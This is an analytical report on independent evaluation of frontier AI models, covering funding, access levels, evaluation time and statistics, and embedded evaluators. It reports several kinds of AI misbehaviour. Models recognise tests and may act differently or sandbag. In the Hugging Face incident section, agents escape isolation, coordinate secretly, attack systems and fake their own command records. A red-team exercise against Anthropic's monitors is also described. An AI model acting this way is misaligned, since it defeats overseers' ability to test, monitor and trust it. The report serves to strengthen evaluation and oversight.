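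With philanthropic funding, the developer no longer pays the evaluator but still chooses it. METR says it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI had enlisted METR's staff. A donor-funded evaluator can choose its own research topics and publish about models that are already on sale, but the developer still has to invite it to do any work that needs the developer's cooperation.

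The sums have become large for a small field. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months to pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and other work. Less than two years earlier, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced about $17 million for METR as its share of a $38 million project with the research organisation RAND. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. Commitments can cover several years, so METR's annual budget may have grown by much less than these figures suggest. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026.

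*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR's fundraising weakens the claim that it is insufficient, at least for a well-known evaluator. But philanthropic support is still unpredictable, since donors can lose interest, and a less famous organisation may never have attracted any.

Donors can also have a financial stake in the companies being evaluated. METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts from AI company employees but not from outside investors in those companies. Longterm Wiki lists Jaan Tallinn among Anthropic's early investors. He has also been the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR credits among its sources of support. If METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a model, that conclusion could cost one of METR's backers money.

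It's unclear whether such a donor would prefer reassuring or alarming findings. Many people who fund AI evaluation do so because they fear AI, and they tend to see an alarming report as confirmation that their money was well spent. An evaluator that keeps finding nothing may struggle to justify another grant. A sceptic could therefore reasonably suspect donor-funded evaluators of being too gentle with Anthropic or too pessimistic about AI in general.

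Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators ask than over the answers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, argued in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". A funder is entitled to set priorities, but researchers who want grants will work on the problems in the call. The effect is stronger where one donor dominates. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists on its *Support Us* page $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. It would struggle to replace a donor of that size.

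An evaluator also has an interest in its own survival, whoever funds it. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluation organisations have put themselves in a position where they sometimes have an incentive to side with AI companies against regulation. This is a reason to read their policy advice carefully, but a weaker reason to doubt their test results. The concern would apply at least as much to evaluators who depend on developers' fees.

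For a single report, donor money is better than developer money because a donor normally has many reasons to renew or end a grant, while the developer under review cares a great deal about that report. Having many donors helps further, because no single donor can threaten the evaluator's budget. However, donors with similar views could still all neglect the same question.

### Governments and insurers

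A government institute can test models without asking a company or a donor for money. The UK's AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its US counterpart, CAISI, has far less. Governments could pay for a much larger system, though they would still have to recruit the specialists. An institute decides what to test, but it also needs the developer's consent unless the law gives it a right of access.

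A government institute can face pressure from politicians. Ministers who want a developer to build data centres in their country may not welcome a report that its model is unsafe, and they control the institute's budget. In the United States, CNBC reported that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", which does not suggest that he wants harsh findings. Gujarat is also a warning against relying on government evaluators, because its private audits began as a remedy for disappointing government inspections.

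Insurers have a more direct reason to want the truth, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a brewery boiler explosion killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An AI insurer could likewise choose the evaluator and offer a lower premium after a good report. The developer could still look for an insurer with a lenient evaluator, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

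The market for insuring catastrophic AI risks barely exists yet. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers lack a trusted third-party basis for judging these risks, and that independent verification would let them enter. So insurers can hardly pay to build up the evaluators they are waiting for. Unlike a boiler explosion, the failure of one AI model could also hurt people in many countries at once. Because an insurer pays only up to its policy limit, it has little financial reason to investigate how far a disaster's losses could exceed that limit. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would need strong liability laws behind it. Insurers look most useful for ordinary, frequent losses, for which they can collect data.

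### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a single AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With the spending figures they used, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, that comes to about $10 million to $50 million each. Three companies paying $30 million apiece would supply $90 million a year, roughly what Britain spends on AISI. Brundage and colleagues also think a small levy could fund a substantial expansion of the field, but they recommend no particular funding model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

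Even with that much money available, evaluators would be short of staff. A fund could help by paying for training and by giving evaluators enough steady work to hire ahead of demand. A developer buying one evaluation at a time has no reason to do either.

The fund would use two of the reforms tested in Gujarat, outside selection and payment from a pool. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators should rotate away from a company after a set period. Gujarat's old system had such a limit, but false reporting was still widespread, presumably because an auditor leaving one factory still had to please the next. Rotation should work better if the fund makes the next appointment. The proposal has no equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks. They would be worth adding, and the fund could do this by paying a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

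Developers would then put pressure on the fund instead. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to help start the fund with initial money, and an independent non-profit to run it with advice from industry and civil society. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. If several companies threaten to leave together, the fund's managers may start to favour evaluators that no company finds too troublesome. A compulsory levy would largely remove that threat, but a legislature would have to impose it.

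A compulsory levy would still not guarantee an evaluator access to the model. The fund could assign METR to a developer that had just fallen out with METR, and the developer could decline to provide the model. Gujarat's factories could not refuse in this way, because a plant could be closed for failing to submit an audit. A fund without such a power could at least publish the refusal and decline to pay for a replacement chosen by the developer. That would deter a company that cares about its reputation, but probably not one that expects the report to be more damaging than the published refusal.

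## How much access does an evaluator need?

How much access a developer should give an evaluator depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator can check some claims with only an ordinary user's access to the model, but can't check others without reading the developer's files.

### From queries to interviews

The minimum is black-box access, which lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to prove that a model can do something if it succeeds when asked, for example by producing a working attack on a piece of software. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability, held back, or needed a better prompt.

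Reasoning traces help show whether the model tried. If it gives a wrong answer to a chemistry question, the trace may contain an honest attempt with a mistake in one step, or a decision to get the answer wrong.

If the model refuses to answer, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards to find out what it can answer. The developer supplies a version it hasn't trained to refuse and switches off any separate filters on inputs and outputs. Testing this version shows what an attacker could do with the model after getting round the safeguards.

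Such a version may still perform below its best because nobody has trained it for the task. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses, can show whether a modest effort would bring out the ability. OpenAI asked this question about its downloadable model, gpt-oss.

Access to a model's weights and internal states helps an evaluator find out whether the model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Weights are the learned numbers that govern the model's computations, and internal states are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Someone who can only prompt and fine-tune the model would have to find the trigger by luck. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes methods of searching for traces of a backdoor in the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its outputs are to small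 changes in its inputs or weights.

Training records can show whether a model scored well on a test because it is capable or because the test questions leaked into its training data. They can also show whether the developer rewarded the model for reasoning that looked harmless, in which case its reasoning traces are less trustworthy.

Logs of internal use show what the model does in ordinary work at the company rather than in tests. An evaluator could use them to count how often the company's agents evaded a restriction last month, which they couldn't learn by inspecting the weights. Staff interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a planned test or whether anyone objected to the risk report.

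This order roughly follows how much of its business the developer exposes, but a later form of access doesn't replace an earlier one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a backdoor can be very hard to find by prompting, even for someone who has the full training dataset.

### The taxonomy of January 2026

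The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models, requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues try to define it by separating what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

They divide access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Their black-box category is wider than usual because it includes raw reasoning traces and versions of the model without safeguards. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change all the internal states and fine-tune the model in any way.

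The information covers training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own tests, and its safeguards. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the developer's tests, minimal disclosure may be only an assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With substantial disclosure, the developer describes its methods, and with comprehensive disclosure, it provides full reports and transcripts.

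Charnock and colleagues combine these into three Access Levels, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit justifies. AL1 combines black-box access with mostly minimal information, and they think it may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 adds grey-box access and more information, for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information, and they suggest it for a large jump in capability where the release decision depends on the evaluation. All three levels assume at least 20 business days.

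The main argument for more access is that it reduces false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. Charnock and colleagues think it would also reduce false positives, where the evaluator overestimates the danger. An evaluator that can repeat a test that gave a surprising result, and knows how the developer ran its own tests, is less likely to report a fluke. Developers have an interest in avoiding false positives, so wider access can benefit them too.

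The evidence for the top level comes from models with public weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. That seems fair, since companies have already offered most of its parts separately.

The taxonomy doesn't cover logs of internal use or staff interviews. These matter little for evaluating dangerous capabilities, which are its subject, but they are important for judging how a model tends to behave. The labels also vary between reports. A later report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses AL1 to AL3 but moves raw reasoning traces and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from the first level to the second. An evaluator that reports "AL1 access" should therefore list what it received.

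### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in real use, hide an ability, or behave worse if it works out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real work, and never in a task it recognises as a test. An evaluator runs 100 tests. If the model recognises none of them, the chance of seeing no violations is about 0.6%. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance rises to about 60%. An evaluator with only black-box access couldn't tell how many tests the model had recognised.

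*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model whether each transcript came from a test, using up to five questions that they selected separately for each model. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The top score, for Claude Opus 4.6, means that the model will rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

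Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests without a prompt to look for them. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The models also responded partly to writing style. In a side experiment, all six models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. So the scores show that many tests are recognisable, but not how often a model notices a test while taking it or changes its behaviour as a result. They also don't cover the most capable models of autumn 2026.

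A second approach is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. But the count misses cases where a model notices the test and doesn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's version of this measure, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes the company's warning that other analysis, some of it from outside, confounded the result.

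In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six models with public weights compute with what they write. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research; the prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal states across the pairs to get a direction inside each model, then measured how far new prompts moved the model along it. At each model's best layer, this measure scored above 0.7, on the same scale as before, at separating real conversations from questions in an honesty test.

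At least 93.9% of the models' answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, as judged by another model. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would show such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. But when the researchers pushed some models' internal states towards the "evaluator" side, those models mentioned tests more often.

This is good evidence that an evaluator can't rely on a model's output to reveal what the model has detected. It is weaker evidence that the signal amounts to awareness, because real chats and honesty tests also differ in style and subject. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones. But an evaluator without access to the models' internal states couldn't have run the comparison at all.

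Evaluation awareness has already led one outside organisation to decline to issue an assessment of a frontier model. Heidari and colleagues report that the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* names the organisation as Apollo Research. Anthropic has also reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

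### Two claims and what they require

An evaluator needs quite different access to check the claim "this model cannot help a novice make a pathogen" than to check the claim "this model does not behave differently when tested".

| Form of access | Cannot help a novice make a pathogen | Does not behave differently when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Required, to run the tests at all | Required, but good behaviour alone proves little |
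| Reasoning traces | Required, to see whether the model tried | Required, to catch any mention of a test |
| Version without safeguards | Required, because a refusal hides knowledge | Not required, because the claim concerns the version people use |
| Fine-tuning | Required if users could retrain the model, and otherwise a check on hidden ability | Helpful at most |
| Internal states | Helpful, if the model may be underperforming on purpose | Required, to look for recognition the model doesn't state |
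| Training records | Helpful, to see which biology data got past the filters | Required, to see whether training taught the model to behave well in recognisable tests |
| Logs of internal use | Rarely useful | Required, as a record of behaviour outside tests |
| Staff interviews | Helpful, to learn which tests the developer dropped | Helpful, to learn how its tests differ from real work |

The pathogen claim is about ability, so one clear success disproves it. The evaluator must try as hard as a determined attacker would and then judge whether a novice could use the result, which may require a trial with novices. If the developer claims only that its safeguards would stop a novice, the evaluator must also test the final safeguards.

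The second claim compares a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and an evaluator that can only run tests sees just the former. Before release, logs of the company's own use of the model are often the main record of real use. Highly realistic tests could replace some of those logs, but the evaluator would need to know that the model believed the tests were real, and examining its internal states can help with that. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers suppressed or strengthened a model's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested, and its safety-related behaviour changed. If a model behaves just as well with those signs suppressed, the claim becomes more believable.

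### What four companies gave METR

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received more access than most evaluators get. The report examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, with raw reasoning traces. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

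According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies shared details of their models' architecture that helped show whether a model could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. They also described their monitoring systems and cases of misleading reasoning, and some reported incidents privately. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

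For this last item, METR relied on the companies' statements. With training records, it could have looked for rewards that had this effect without anyone intending it. METR's summary of the assessment mentions neither fine-tuning nor access to internal states.

Anthropic gave more access in a separate project that one of its staff started. A METR researcher worked inside the company for some weeks, with access to internal systems, and acted as a misbehaving AI model trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. The other three companies had no equivalent arrangement.

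### The case against wide access

The most serious objection to giving evaluators more access is that a model's weights could be stolen. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or supervision, and the developer can't take it back. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its model LLaMA, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the RUSI report (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), classifies this as accidental exposure through inadequate protection. Meta had handed out copies, so the leak is a strong reason not to do that again, but a much weaker reason to stop evaluators from using a model on the developer's own servers.

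Even limited access can reveal a developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders recovered part of a commercial model from the probabilities it returned with its answers. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat the safeguards would be valuable to criminals, and a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to carry out its own attack. People who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

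Giving evaluators access also burdens the developer's staff, who have to build the interface, vet the evaluators, answer their questions and remove secrets from documents. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have nobody with the right experience, or that those who do may be too busy. A developer about to launch a model needs the same engineers for the launch.

The threat from evaluators is hard to estimate. Most of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe involve criminals, rivals, contractors or insiders rather than evaluators. That is mildly reassuring, but companies disclose few such incidents, and few evaluators have had deep access.

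### The proposed safeguards

Most of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues suggest would let evaluators use sensitive material without taking it away. Evaluators could examine a model's internal states through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could read sensitive documents in a supervised room, use accounts that expire automatically, and see only what their task requires. Audit trails would record what they opened, and confidentiality agreements would give the developer a legal remedy for leaks. A single liaison and standard terms would reduce the work for the developer's staff.

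Another option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which two parties can run a test without seeing each other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but was not currently feasible. METR has since spent weeks inside Anthropic, which shows that it is feasible for at least one researcher at one company.

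Hurel and colleagues try to match safeguards to risks. They worked with 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, and had support from Google, which has an interest in how much access people come to expect. Their access–risk matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight risks, including theft, safety bypass, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. The ratings rest largely on expert judgement.

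The matrix rates the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the most dangerous kind of access. It carries a high risk of tampering, safety bypass, harmful use and access that outlasts the evaluation. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure, and access to training data carries a high risk of helping a rival rebuild the model. Even ordinary queries carry a high risk of safety bypass, though customers can attempt that too. The matrix has no row for staff interviews or logs of internal use, so it offers little guidance on much of what METR received.

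Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for every risk in the matrix except tampering, and say whether the developer or both sides should be responsible. Against theft, for example, they propose enclaves that prevent anyone from exporting the weights, screening of evaluators' staff, and an obligation to destroy data afterwards. Expiring credentials and regular checks for forgotten accounts are cheap and would help with every kind of access, so a developer has little excuse for omitting them.

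### Where security and rigour still conflict

Fine-tuning is one of the best ways to uncover a hidden ability, and it falls in the matrix's most dangerous category. A developer can reduce the danger by running the training on its own servers with examples the evaluator supplies, but the developer can then see those examples. If they resemble the evaluator's test questions and end up in the next model's training data, the test loses its value.

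Monitoring has a similar drawback. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review the patterns in their queries. Anyone reading these logs could see what an evaluator suspects before the investigation is finished. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may avoid an awkward line of inquiry if the people who built the model can watch. Giving the logs to a security team that can't share them with those people would reduce this problem, but the evaluator would have to trust the company to enforce that restriction.

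Limiting evaluators' access to what their task requires works well when they know in advance what they need, as with most of the pathogen tests, but badly when they are following a lead. A strange entry in a usage log may point them to a particular training run, and from there to a discussion among staff. If each step needs a new request, the developer learns where the inquiry is going and can refuse the most important one. The employee-level access promised for embedded evaluators is meant to avoid this, but it exposes far more than any single test would need.

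When the model stays on the developer's servers, the evaluator also has to trust the developer about which model it is testing. The interface could return answers from an older version, or from one with an extra filter, and the evaluator might not be able to tell. Giving the evaluator the weights would remove that doubt, but the weights could then leak, as LLaMA's did. A trusted third party could instead confirm that the tested and released models have the same weights, though it would need access to both.

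## How much time does an evaluation need?

An evaluator with generous access can still run out of days, and running the tests takes up only some of them.

### Where the days go

The evaluator first has to get its tools running, which means connecting its software to the developer's systems, finding out why some tasks crash, and asking the developer to lift any limits that get in the way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face break-in, filters against hacking interfered with METR's analysis until OpenAI switched them off.

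The evaluator then works on elicitation, using better prompts, better tools and perhaps some fine-tuning, before doing the test runs. Afterwards, someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the model did in each run, and follow up on anything strange, usually with more runs or a question to the developer's staff. Finally, the evaluator writes a report and the developer checks it for secrets. In the Hugging Face case, this last stage took a week and two rounds of redactions.

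Suppose an evaluator plans for 20 working days: five for tools, four for elicitation, three for runs, three for reading transcripts, two for following up surprises and three for the report. The developer then cuts the time to ten days. The tools still take five and the report three, which leaves two days for everything else. The evaluator needs the runs to get a result, but it will cut elicitation and follow-up first, because it can stop elicitation at any point and still have a score to report, and it can leave a strange transcript unexplained.

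Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. These evaluators rely instead on public benchmarks and shared prompts, which tend to find only the obvious problems. AISI considers it an open question which measures evaluators should prioritize when time and staff are limited, including in elicitation.

Rushing an evaluation biases the result towards "no danger found" because most of the resulting mistakes lower the model's score. A crashed tool counts as a failure by the model, and so does a refusal that a better prompt would have avoided. Rushing can also cause false alarms, for example if a model scores well because it saw the questions in training. But a developer has much more reason to challenge an alarming result before release than a reassuring one.

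### How many runs rule out a rare failure?

Even with perfect tools, an evaluator needs many runs to show that a failure is rare. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the outcome of one run has no effect on any other, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5%. At any higher true rate, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

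A hundred clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, leave open a failure rate of up to 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. At that rate, a popular model that does a million tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day. If each run lasts eight hours and the evaluator can do 50 at once, 3,000 runs take 60 rounds, or 480 hours. That is 20 days of running day and night, not counting the time needed to read the transcripts.

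An evaluator with one week could complete 1,050 such runs if its tools worked from the first hour, and could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 350. With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs and 32 days.

More computing power can make an evaluation much faster. Doing 500 runs at once cuts the original 20 days to two. Developers control this through rate limits, which cap how much text an evaluator can put through a model per minute. OpenAI raised METR's limit tenfold between its first and last visits, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days.

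The 3,000 runs may not be independent. They might consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each. If the model always misbehaves on certain tasks and never on others, the repeats add nothing, and the evaluator has only 30 observations. The upper bound is then about 10% of tasks. That bound applies to real use only if the tasks resemble real use and the model behaves as it would there, which it may not do if it recognises a test.

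Runs can also affect one another. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and METR concluded that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. An evaluator who tested the same agents in proper isolation would probably have missed this, no matter how many runs they did.

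The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the evaluator catches only half, it needs 6,000 clean-looking runs instead of 3,000. METR's first search for deception in the Hugging Face transcripts missed that agents had faked some records of their own commands. After coming across some examples, METR ran a targeted search and found at least 96 cases. So 3/*n* is a best case, and the real uncertainty is nearly always larger.

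### Long tasks and changing models

Extra computers let an evaluator do more runs at once, but they don't make a single run finish sooner. As models take on longer tasks, a test window that used to be long enough can become too short. If one run takes five days, only four rounds fit into 20 days. Doing 50 runs at once then gives 200 runs in total, for an upper bound of 1.5%. A bug that appears on the fourth day of a run also wastes four days of the test window.

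A short run can also end before the worst behaviour starts. The agents' main message board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A test that ended on 9 July would have recorded a lot of cheating but not the attack.

Giving evaluators more time before release means they have to start on an earlier version of the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator's version is too different from the released one. If an early version can design a working cyberattack, the final one probably can too, but if it can't, the final one may have gained the ability through further training. Findings about safeguards and tendencies are even less likely to hold for the final version, since developers often adjust both just before a launch, as OpenAI did with the safeguards on GPT-5.5.

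The best compromise is probably for evaluators to build and debug their tests on an early version of the model and keep the last part of the window for testing the final version. This works only if the developer stops changing the model before the window ends.

### How long evaluators have had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

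By 2026, some outside reviews were much longer. METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data for its October review, and METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on a pilot study of OpenAI's monitoring. But these reviews examined how a company worked or monitored its agents, and had no launch date to meet. They don't show that evaluators now get more time with a new model before release, when the developer has most to lose from waiting.

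### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of an evaluator running short of time. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. The investigation covered only events between 26 June and 13 July, and left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators also did not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, or the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

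The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for a broader set and received about 200 more. The full contents of the main message board, about 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. They submitted a draft on 1 August with a warning that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

Two days later, they sent OpenAI a proposal for a more complete set of data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It also invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

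On this second visit, the investigators measured the gap in the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of the fifteen to a transcript they had. OpenAI later repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

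OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and collected about 1,200 transcripts, and the investigators returned on 15 and 16 August to read them. Including the earlier ones, they now had about 1,300 different transcripts. They repeated their test and matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, though a few matches were uncertain.

The new transcripts changed their understanding of the incident. They learned that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed one command when the computer had run another. All the faking they found was small-scale. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was an agent's name, usually for one that had assigned work to many of the others.

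If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR would have had to report on less than a third of the activity, without knowing how small a share that was. It would have disclosed its doubts, but readers could not have judged how serious they were. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit and for handing over data that made the findings more detailed and more embarrassing. Still, OpenAI could have refused the extension.

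Six days were still too few. The investigators searched for large joint projects and team structures among the agents, but didn't have time to read and use much of what they found. They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They could cover as much material as they did only because AI agents did most of the reading, but those agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. One of them described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

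OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about the main model's training. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

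The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers have reason to be careful with the report's tone, because they can't tell which phrases the investigators softened, but the footnote gives them no reason to reject the report's facts.

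The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry that covers the causes in training could take weeks or months. Two days might be enough for a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts, provided the evaluator publishes the findings as a first report and has a date for returning.

### Setting a minimum

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers that sign it to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Its guidance gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what suits most risks and methods, and covers outside evaluators as well as the developer's own. Charnock and colleagues at one point overstate this guidance by calling it a requirement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that developers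 may choose other ways of complying with the EU AI Act.

A fixed minimum is easy to check, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back doesn't have to negotiate for it. But a period far longer than a minor update needs can still be far too short for a model that works on its own for a week. The US Supreme Court was also wary of fixed numbers in *United States v. Cronic* (1984), when it refused to presume that 25 days was too little time for a lawyer to prepare a complicated fraud defence.

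Developers could also give evaluators a fixed minimum, such as 20 days, but waste much of it. The count should start when the evaluator's tools work on the developer's systems, and pause whenever access fails. The Code's list of tasks ends with analysis, so time for writing and redaction should be added. Signatories must also provide enough computing power for repeat runs, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable.

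A second option is to scale the time to the model's capability. The Code already does some of this. It requires the time to suit the risk and the novelty of the method, and it allows developers to skip outside evaluation for a model no riskier than one already assessed. But somebody has to estimate the model's capability before the evaluation, and a developer making that estimate has a reason to call every new model a small improvement. Quick benchmark tests would limit this, but they can miss the abilities that a longer evaluation is meant to find.

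It would be better to scale the time to the claim being tested. If a developer claims that its agents misbehave less than once in 1,000 runs, testing that claim in effect requires 3,000 runs. How long those take depends on the length of each run and the computing power available. The evaluator can then add time for the other work. A developer that finds the total too long can buy more computing power or make a weaker claim.

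Continuous review avoids much of the problem. An evaluator that works with the developer all year has its tools ready, tests successive versions during training, and can follow up on surprising results later. Under the Code, developers already have to run lighter tests at set points in a model's life and give enough outside evaluators free access to the most advanced versions after release. However, an evaluator that works continuously may never have to commit to a conclusion before a launch, and its findings about an earlier version may not apply to the final one. It therefore still needs a protected period with the final model. That period can be much shorter than 20 days if the tests are ready and there is enough computing power, but it must be long enough for any very long tasks to finish.

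### The cost of waiting

Developers object that delay is expensive. A leading model may stay ahead of its rivals for only a few months, so a four-week wait can use up a good part of its commercial life. Users also wait longer for the model's benefits, which might include finding security flaws before criminals do. And if only careful developers wait, they lose customers to careless ones.

The developer can avoid some of the delay by letting evaluators prepare during training and by paying for more runs at once. Deeper access can also save time. If evaluators can see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, they need fewer samples for the same precision. Documents are less useful when time is short, because an evaluator with a week may not have time to read them.

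While the evaluators finish, a developer can also release a model to a small group of customers, or with its riskiest functions switched off. This makes sense if the remaining concern is misuse by the general public. It's a poor solution if the concern is that the model's agents might break out of the systems they run in, because they can do that before the model has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

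## Who controls what embedded evaluators see and publish?

An evaluator that works inside a developer can see far more than one that only gets limited time to test a model. But most of what it sees is confidential, so how much the public learns depends largely on its contract. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for the pilot study of OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. Reuters reported that escorts accompanied the researchers on site and that they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI could redact their public summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redactions independently, so readers can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI removed.

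### The October negotiations

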